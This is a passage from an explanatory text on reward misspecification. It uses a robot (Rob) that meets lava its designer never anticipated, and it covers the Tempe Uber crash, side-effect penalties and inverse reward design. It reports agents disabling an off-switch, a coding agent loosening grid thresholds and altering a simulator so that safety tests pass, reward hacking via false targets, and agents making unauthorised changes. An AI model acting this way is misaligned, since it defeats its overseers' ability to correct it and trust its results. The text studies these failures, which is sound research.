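Averaging the class rewards, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, removes the sudden jumps, and the two neighbouring lava cells from before now have nearly equal rewards. But the probabilities are never negative and always add up to one, so the average always lies between −0.2 and +1. If Alice's true reward for lava is −10, no set of probabilities can produce it. The lowest reward Rob could give lava is −0.2, the reward for grass, and only if the classifier were certain that the lava was grass.

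| Reading | Raw-observation reward | Reward of the chosen category | Probability-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.61 + k | 1 | 0.51 |
| Lava at ten times the strength | 6.1 + 10k | 1 | 0.998 |
| Any reading with equal probabilities | depends on the reading | a tie | 0.3 |

The last row is a problem for remedies that aim to lower confidence. Equal probabilities are the lowest confidence possible with three categories, but they give lava a reward of 0.3, the same as the blind guess of a network fitted to equal numbers of samples. Rob still prefers lava to dirt.

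The bound also has an advantage, because the classifier-based reward for a cell, even a misclassified one, never exceeds the reward for the target. By contrast, with the smallest-norm weights, where k = 0, the raw-observation reward for the stronger lava signal is 6.1, about six times the target's.

TerrainNet predicts the share of each terrain type in a cell, partly because one cell can contain both dirt and bush. A weighted average of the terrain costs is sensible for such a cell. If a classifier outputs half target and half dirt for lava, averaging the two rewards is not justified in the same way, because lava is not a mixture of target and dirt. Meng and colleagues list TerrainNet's lack of uncertainty estimates as a limitation, and warn that the system could predict the far side of a cliff as a ramp.

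Repeated observations don't necessarily help either. Li, Chen and colleagues describe a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and gives one cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its probability of having found gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and keeps rising with each further dig. But every dig in that cell has the same outcome, so the probability should stay at 0.3. A classifier may likewise make the same error on all ten pictures of the same lava. Their most successful method learns to allow for such repetition from histories labelled with the correct stage of the task, but Alice has no labelled histories that include lava. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels, and their agents perform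 about as well as agents given a handwritten one. However, noisy labels for known events are an easier problem than an event with no label.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's planner relied on categories but did not use a trained reward, so the case bears only on what happens when a system acts on labels that do not fit.

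The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car's software, which could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The planner predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its category. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the planner treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

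The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over roughly the next four seconds, the label switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, but was never pedestrian. The sensors tracked her across the road throughout, but each time the label changed, the planner discarded the past positions that showed she was moving and usually predicted that she would stand still. The planner detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced out of concern about false alarms.

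The software already had a category for unknown objects, but it gave little protection because the planner's rule was to treat objects in that category as stationary. Alice would have the same problem with a "none of these" class if she gave it a reward of zero.

The classifier was one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the possible goals of a pedestrian, and changed the planner to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.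 Keeping past positions is the more general fix, because it helps with any moving object that the classifier labels inconsistently, while the new goal covers only the case that the engineers had already seen.

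## How wrong values lead to side effects and reward hacking

A wrong reward for lava does harm only when Rob uses it to plan a route. The planner adds up the rewards along many routes and picks the route with the highest total, so errors do not average out. It favours routes through cells whose rewards are too high, while a reward that is too low usually just makes Rob take a detour.

### The planner finds the overvalued cells

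Suppose a closed-set classifier labels each lava cell as target, dirt or grass with equal probability, independently of the other cells. If p is the probability of the label "target" and the map has n lava cells, the chance of at least one false target is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/3 and n = 5, this probability is 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same mechanism, without the calculation, to explain why the literal agent did worse with a classifier-based reward. They say that the classifier labels each cell before the cell gets a reward, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as target.

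With Alice's rewards of +1, +0.1 and −0.2, the average lava cell in this example is worth 0.3, but the planner searches for the best of the five, which is worth 0.88 on average. A better classifier makes false targets rarer, but they still become likely when there are enough lava cells. If p is 1 per cent, five lava cells produce a false target 5 per cent of the time, a hundred do so 63 per cent of the time, and five hundred almost always do.

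This result depends heavily on the assumption that the labels are independent. If the classifier gives a whole lava field the same label, the chance of a false target stays at 1/3 however large the field is. p also depends on where lava lies among the known terrains. In the four-channel example, with noise of 0.1 in each channel, the nearest-mean classifier would label about 98 per cent of lava cells as target, so the number of cells would hardly matter.

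Rewards vary less between lava cells when Alice fits the reward to raw observations. The same noise changes the smallest-norm reward for a lava cell by only about 0.1, so selecting the best of five cells gains about 0.12 over the average, compared with 0.58 for the random labels. The lava cells are either all attractive or all unattractive, depending on k.

### Indifference and attraction

In Alice's first map, the target is worth +10, each cell of dirt −1 and each cell of grass −3. The dirt path has a total reward of 5, and the straight line to the target crosses three cells of lava. In this example, the run ends when Rob reaches anything the classifier labels as target.

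| Label given to lava | Total through the lava | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 − 9 = 1 | Takes the dirt path |
| Dirt | 10 − 3 = 7 | Crosses the lava as a short cut |
| Target | 10 | Drives into the first lava cell and stops there |

If the classifier labels lava as dirt, the result is a negative side effect: Rob enters the lava only because it is on the way to the target. If it labels lava as target, the result is reward hacking, because Rob gets the reward for reaching the target without reaching it. One missing category can therefore cause either problem. If the label is grass, Rob avoids the lava by luck. With raw observations, the reward for lava is 0.61 + k, which can produce the same range of outcomes, depending on k.

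The difference shows when the lava is two cells of dirt behind Rob's starting point. A robot that mistakes lava for dirt now never touches it, but one that mistakes it for the target turns round, since 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 5. Side effects therefore depend on whether the hazard lies in the way, and Alice could prevent many of them by choosing where Rob works. False targets attract the robot from a distance, and a planner that searches further finds more of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built one version of their test around this attraction, with lava that looks like the target to one of two sensors.

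Some conflict between the proxy and the true reward is almost unavoidable once lava is on the map. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. Alice's proxy and her true reward rank all policies identically on her training maps, but a single lava cell within Rob's reach normally makes the rankings differ. The theorem does not establish how much harm follows, or whether Rob will choose one of the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

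### Attributes that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad an omission can get. The world is described by L attributes, and a person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each one. The robot's proxy depends on only J < L of these attributes, and is also continuous and strictly increasing in each of those. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually reaches the highest feasible value of the proxy.

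Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have settled.

Their own example is a content recommender whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach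 zero. The designers would see early improvement and might take it as evidence that the proxy works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that Theorem 1 does not imply that the final state is bad. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) Optimising the proxy then eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

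The example of lava on the short cut fits this model fairly well, with the condition of Rob's wheels as the omitted attribute. If wearing the wheels increases progress towards the target, an optimiser will wear them out, however small the gain.

The model fits Rob's case less well in other respects. Because C rises with every attribute, reducing any attribute must free resources the robot can use, but Rob gains nothing by damaging its wheels in lava that lies off its route. The model also assumes that the proxy rewards changes in the right direction for every attribute it includes. A classifier that labels lava as target breaks this assumption, because the proxy then rises as Rob drives into lava. The theorems therefore cover side effects but not attraction to lava, which can damage Rob in a single drive, without a long process of optimisation. Finally, the model does not separate training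 from deployment. Its omitted attributes are present from the start, so a person could at least measure them.

### Fixed objectives and capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a designer would have to give an agent for a fixed objective to be safe. They consider consequentialist rewards, which depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward.

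They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about the designer's wishes. In their example, a superintelligent robot maximises a random function of its camera images and might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images. They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a safety threshold that lies between the two values.

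The argument is easiest to follow in their toy version. Sort all outcomes at random into L groups, and let the environment make only one group attainable. The designer does not know which, so the outcome that her proxy ranks highest in each group has to be safe. If pointing out one safe outcome takes a certain number of bits, doing it for every group takes L times as many. The general result is

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

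The left side is the information that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r\*. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward behind that value. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities of heads, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

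Alice is in a similar position. She writes the reward before she knows what Rob will encounter, and it has to assign the right value to all of it, including lava.

The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A designer could supply that much, although meeting a lower bound does not make the objective safe. Marklund and his co-authors reach totals too large to supply by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome and that the agent needs millions or billions of them.

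Capability is central to their account. They describe a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to get a code change accepted. A further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, states that even a proxy with very little information can beat the contemporary value if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. The theorem assumes that some uninformed policies are better than others, and it proves that a suitable penalty strength exists but doesn't show how to find it.

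The claim that incompetence is safe holds where bad outcomes are hard to reach. Limited ability protects Rob less, because lava lies on open ground and a robot steering at random would eventually roll into it.

The most questionable assumption is probably that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People do generalise, and someone who knows that Alice dislikes fire can guess her view of lava. Marklund and his co-authors address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The bound stays large if the outcomes in a cluster are all attainable together or all unattainable together. But for a broad cluster such as "Rob stays on the path", some member is nearly always attainable, and the multiplier 1/p then shrinks towards 1. The proof also assumes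 that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, which is doubtful for people whose preferences formed in the world they live in. It covers only fixed objectives. Marklund and his co-authors expect an agent that keeps learning about its designer's preferences to do better, and they leave open whether a trained system with frozen parameters behaves like a maximiser.

### Penalties that need no name for the harm

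Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem they study disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, because a suitable proxy then rises only when true utility does. They also acknowledge that it is hard to leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged. Side-effect penalties are meant to approximate this without a list of harms. They lower the agent's reward when it reduces what it could still do afterwards.

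Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline state).

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted differently, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

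d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it pays. If the task is to make an omelette, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the charge for the eggs.

The choice of baseline affects which side effects an agent causes. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on small grids. When they compared the current state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they instead compared the current state with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, since it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent avoided both behaviours with their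 preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could still collect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

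penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues used it to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch, since doing so preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose. They compared the methods on five small grids.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
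|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a pacing person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | passes | fails | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

The version of relative reachability in this comparison used the world without the agent as its baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and their rule for what to penalize. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. This suggests that the ability to pursue one aim tends to go with the ability to pursue many others, at least on a small grid.

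These results relied on information that Alice would not have. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by picking the one of eight values that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models of the environment. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids, while AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward.

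### What the penalties do about lava

Suppose Rob's world model correctly predicts that crossing lava will let Rob reach the target but wreck its wheels, and Alice wants to keep using Rob afterwards. On a map with 100 positions, Rob would lose access to nearly all of them, so relative reachability would be close to its maximum of 1. The shortcut over lava labelled as dirt was worth 7 and the path was worth 5, so any β comfortably above 2 keeps Rob on the path, even though nobody named lava or gave it a reward.

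AUP has more difficulty keeping Rob away from lava labelled as target than from lava labelled as dirt. Suppose the lava disables Rob at once. A disabled robot can earn no auxiliary reward, so the AUP penalty is exactly λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default. With Alice's later rewards, lava labelled as dirt is worth 0.1 − 0.67 = −0.57, so Rob keeps away. Lava labelled as target is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, which is still more than the 0.1 for a cell of dirt.

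A larger λ may not help. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the real goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more. Reaching the goal therefore incurred the same penalty, λ, as being destroyed, and with λ above 1 the agent never went there. If Rob stays in service after it arrives, only entering the lava incurs the full penalty, and a λ slightly above 1 keeps Rob out of the lava but still lets it go to the goal.

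Comparing with doing nothing can also miss side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if Rob is on a slope and would roll into the lava anyway, driving into it adds no penalty.

Both penalties assume an accurate model. If Rob's model receives only the classifier's labels, and the classifier labels lava as dirt, the model predicts that Rob will drive on as usual. In that prediction, no position becomes harder to reach and no auxiliary value changes, so both penalties are zero. The same classifier error therefore makes both the reward and the safeguard wrong. A model that uses raw readings does receive channel four, but it has no data on what a high reading there means for the wheels, so its prediction is as much an extrapolation as the fitted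 reward was.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that small improvements to the model will not solve the problem. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, any two models that do not rank all policies identically are exploitable, excluding models under which every policy is equally good. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the damage stays below a chosen level. The theorems concern ordinary rewards, but a penalty computed from a faulty model can hardly be more reliable than the model.

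Moving the problem from values to predictions still helps. Alice's engineers could learn what lava does to wheels from a simulator or from another robot's accident, but no experiment of that kind can reveal how much Alice minds. The benefit is limited to harms that affect what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and a related method, which protect only the agent's own options. A heatproof Rob that injured a bystander might lose none of those options.

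### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a variant that averages only the losses in value, measured against stepwise inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's value functions with scores from any set of evaluators. Their method raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions. In text games, it substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. This approach suits frequent, small harms, but raising λ after Rob's first drive into lava would be too late.

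Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models from 2025 text versions of safety gridworlds without explaining the symbols or the rewards. In the original form of one task, the lava moves between training and test. The best possible score on that task is about 40, but the strongest of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −6.5, and GPT-5-mini averaged −34. Çağatan and Zhao inspected the runs and found that the models correctly took the tiles marked L for lava. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini moved up while it was still beneath a lava tile because it wrongly believed it was in line with the gap. The models could name the hazard and presumably had some idea that it was dangerous, but they still did not avoid it reliably.

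Side effects are also common in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks and found changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 12.8 per cent among runs that achieved the goal, so a reward based on success alone would not have penalised the changes in those runs.

Penalties for named harms can work well. In one experiment in *RLVP* (2026), training with penalties for specified rule violations cut harmful actions roughly sixfold, although the small model involved rarely completed its tasks either way. But it is hard to name every harm in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that scoring rules written before a task often cannot anticipate side effects such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart, and adds a separate check of the whole run afterwards. That check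 can catch the extra item before the next order, but it would come too late to keep Rob out of the lava.

None of these tests covers Alice's case, in which an agent with a reachability or AUP penalty encounters a kind of hazard that was absent from its world model's training data. The penalties also don't use the fact that Alice wrote her reward for maps without lava, which Rob could know. Krakovna and colleagues note that inverse reward design does use this fact, but has to assume that her reward was correct for those maps.

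## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Under inverse reward design (IRD), Rob treats Alice's reward function as one observation about a true reward that Rob cannot see, and interprets the function in light of the maps Alice had in mind. A literal agent treats the function as the definition of its task.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy makes the agent behave, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. They base the inference on this assumption, which covers only behavior in the training environment.

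### From the proxy to a posterior

Rob starts from the reward design problem described earlier, but replaces the unknown true reward with a set of candidates. M̃ is the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an agent with proxy weights w̃ takes route ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). The probability of a route therefore rises exponentially with its proxy reward, but routes with lower proxy reward remain possible.

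Averaging the features over these routes gives φ̃, the expected feature totals in training under that proxy. For Rob, φ̃ might be the average number of cells of dirt and of grass that it would cross. If w\* stands for the true weights, the true value of this behaviour is w\*·φ̃, and the assumption becomes

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one of the best available. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate w once Rob has seen the proxy:

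P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gave the candidate beforehand. Z̃(w) is the normalising constant, the sum (or integral) of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ̃′ is the behaviour each proxy would produce.

Alice's first map is small enough to work out by hand. The target is worth 10 and each cell of dirt −1, and Rob can take a path over five cells of dirt or a short cut over two cells of grass. To keep the sums short, suppose that Rob always takes the best route under its proxy, and that Alice had only two proxies to choose from, one leading to each route. She wrote the one that leads to the path. With β = 1 and three equally probable candidates for the true weight on grass, the results are:

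| True weight on grass | True reward of the path | True reward of the short cut | Chance that Alice writes this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| −30 | 5 | −50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Rob all but rules out −1, because a designer with that preference would have wanted the short cut. Rob gives −3 no extra weight for appearing in her proxy, and even considers it slightly less likely than −30, because a designer whose true value is −3 loses only one point by choosing the wrong proxy and is therefore more likely to make that mistake. With β = 5, the two are almost equally likely.

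Everything Rob learns about grass comes from the normalising constant, which lets him compare what Alice chose with what she could have chosen. The path contains no grass, so exp(β w·φ̃) is e⁵ for all three candidates, and without the constant the posterior would equal the prior.

### Two approximations of the constant

The normalizing constant also makes IRD hard to compute. With real-valued weights, it sums over infinitely many proxies, and finding φ̃′ for each one requires solving a planning problem. Statisticians call such a model doubly intractable.

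One approximation samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each in the training environment, and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate w itself in the sample helped, probably because the behaviour that is best under w contributes the largest term, and omitting it makes the constant too small and the candidate too probable.

The other approximation borrows its constant from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, a demonstrator with weights w takes each route with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), so the constant is a sum over routes and involves no proxies. Raising it to the power β gives

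P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β × P(w).

This is the posterior Rob would have after watching β demonstrations with average features φ̃. Rob works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from that.

The two versions can disagree. With β = 5 on Alice's map, the original formula gives her proxy a probability of 0.99 if the true weight on grass is −3 and 1.00 if it is −30. With the borrowed constant, the probabilities are 0.73⁵ = 0.21 and 1.00, so Rob would consider −30 nearly five times as probable as −3. Five trips in a row along the path would suggest a strong dislike of grass, because a demonstrator who only mildly preferred the path would sometimes have crossed the lawn. However, Alice wrote a single reward function rather than making five trips.

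Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that both posteriors stay the same if every route gains the same amount of some feature. This is reasonable. For example, both of Rob's routes reach the target, so its value of 10 cancels, and the choice between them is no evidence of how much Alice values arriving.

### The weight on channel four

In the four-channel example, Alice's samples did not constrain k, the weight on the last channel. Suppose again that channel four reads zero everywhere in training. Whatever proxy Alice writes, Rob's routes there have a channel-four total of zero, so

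w·φ̃ = w₁φ̃₁ + w₂φ̃₂ + w₃φ̃₃ + k × 0.

The same holds for every term in the normalising constant, so the likelihood does not depend on k. If the prior treats k as independent of the other weights, the posterior on k therefore equals the prior. Smallest-norm regression returned k = 0.

Suppose Rob's prior for k is uniform between −10 and 10. With the other weights at the values Alice's samples gave, lava is worth 0.61 + k. Rob then assigns a 46 per cent probability to lava being worse than grass and 48 per cent to its being better than the target, which fairly describes what Rob knows. Lava's average value is still 0.61, so the posterior protects Rob only if the planner accounts for the spread.

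Sensor noise weakens the result, though much less than it weakened regression. If channel four flickers with a standard deviation of 0.1, the totals for two separate ten-cell routes typically differ by about 0.45. At k = −10.61, the value that gives lava its true reward of −10, that difference is worth nearly five times as much as the target. A designer with that k would want Rob to choose routes based on the flicker. Alice's proxy ignores the flicker, so Rob takes her proxy as evidence against strongly negative values of k. The linear reward causes this problem, as it did in the regression. But a k of 1 typically changes the comparison between routes by only about 0.45, so the posterior stays far wider than the regression's interval of about ±0.03.

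The result also requires Rob's candidate rewards to include channel four. Alice may define her proxy on a classifier's output while Rob considers true rewards defined on the raw channels. But if Rob's candidates are also limited to weights on grass, dirt and target, they don't include k, so Rob can't be uncertain about it.

### The comparison with language

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD with pragmatics, the study of how people interpret an utterance given what the speaker could have said instead. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In recent models of this reasoning, the speaker chooses words for a listener who takes them literally, and a pragmatic listener infers what that speaker probably meant. In IRD, the designer corresponds to the speaker and the literal agent to the literal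 listener.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, formalize the connection. They model many kinds of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, with a rule that maps each option to robot behaviour. For spoken instructions, this gives the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. For proxy rewards, the options are the reward functions the designer might have written, and each maps to the behaviour it produces in training.

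Omitting a feature from the reward is evidence of what the designer wants when that feature was present in training. Suppose lava had lain on the direct line in Alice's training map, and she had left its weight at zero. Rob would have crossed the lava in her tests, and a penalty would have stopped him, so leaving it out would suggest that she does not mind. If the map had no lava, the same reward function would not support that conclusion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves this information out of its model, in which the proxy depends on the true reward but not on the environment the agent acts in. IRD is compatible with this assumption for the deployment environment, but it adds a separate training environment on which the proxy does depend, and Rob has to know what that environment contained.

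### How well real designers fit the model

Some evidence suggests that the inference helps with rewards written by people. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had 30 online participants use sliders to tune reward weights for five grid maps. Treating each person's single reward as evidence, and planning with the average of the posterior, led to better routes on new maps than using the reward as written. Routes improved further when people wrote a separate reward for each map and the likelihoods were multiplied together. Across this study and a second one with a simulated robot arm and 60 participants, separate design took 51 per cent less time on average and reduced regret (the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour) by 70 per cent.

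These participants had an easier job than Alice. The researchers showed them the route to aim for, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and they had to balance known features rather than cope with a new one. Separate design helped most when each map contained only some of the features.

Experts do worse when they start from a goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a version of the small grid world with the hungry and thirsty creature. The practitioners chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward. 68 per cent wrote a reward overfitted to their algorithm or settings, and 53 per cent wrote one whose optimal policy was not the intended one.

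Many of them made the mistake of rating how good each state and action was on its own, although the agent maximises the total reward. Alice's second set of rewards could have this flaw. Dirt earns +0.1 per cell. If reaching the target ends the run and Rob has 20 steps, he earns 2.0 by circling on dirt but only 1.5 by crossing five cells of dirt to the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and does not allow for systematic errors of this kind. If Alice kept such a reward, IRD would infer that she likes Rob to circle. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for IRD's basic idea, because if experts so often miss their own goal, their rewards should not be taken literally.

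A proxy can also fail in the environment its designer wrote it for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 trained policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine reached at least 75 per cent of the reference score under the benchmark's own reward, but the human raters, who were two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking in place. An agent that assumed the benchmark's designers had approved of such behaviour would misjudge their goals.

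In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)*, people compare the behaviour that the proxy produces with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the proxy only where its reward was wrongly high. This does not require the proxy to have worked well in training. The method can repair Alice's reward for circling, but it can correct the reward for lava only if lava appears in the behaviour people compare.

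The remaining premises are about the candidate rewards. The prior must give some probability to the true reward or to something close to it. Rob's even prior from −10 to 10 narrowly excludes −10.61, which hardly matters. A prior from −1 to 1 would matter a great deal, because the lowest reward it allows for lava is −0.39, about the same as two cells of grass. Training provides no evidence about k, so the data cannot correct a prior that is too narrow. Widening the prior does not help if the true reward isn't linear in the features, as in the earlier example with colours.

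### When the designer is wrong about the environment

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object to the idea of one true reward that holds in both the designer's environment and the agent's. In their example, a robot faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the designer mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which takes it to the unsafe state, while a reward that worked in reality would look wrong to her. Their theorem states that in some cases no reward meets the designer's expectations both in her own model of the task and in the real environment, and they conclude that this rules out methods such as IRD.

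Their proof relies on the robot earning nothing in the end states, so the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. A defender of IRD can point out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states. If the supervisor rewards the safe state itself, a robot that knows the wiring will press the correct switch.

The theorem still holds despite this reply, because rewards on states fail in other examples. Suppose Alice wants a delivery robot to have some chance of reaching each of two villages, A and B. One switch sends it to either village with equal probability. She believes the other switch always sends it to A, but it really sends it to B. The first switch is the best choice in her model only if B is worth more than A, but it is the best choice in reality only if A is worth more than B. Inferring a distribution over rewards does not help, because every candidate is a single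 reward that has to work in both her model and reality.

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring the designer's expectations instead. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits some set of states, for example that it never enters a certain cell. Their algorithm uses the written reward and the designer's model of the task to find states that no optimal policy visits in that model, which might be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits, which might be goals. It then looks for a policy that avoids all the possible forbidden states and visits all the possible goals in the real environment. If there isn't one, it asks the designer about a state that prevents this, updates the sets and tries again.

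The tests of the algorithm covered five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. The method labelled IRD asked no questions, and its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

This is weak evidence against IRD, because the researchers replaced its posterior inference with planning on a single reward function that gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative one to every possibly forbidden state. The comparison mainly shows the value of asking questions. The algorithm also received an exact copy of the human's model, which a real robot would have to learn.

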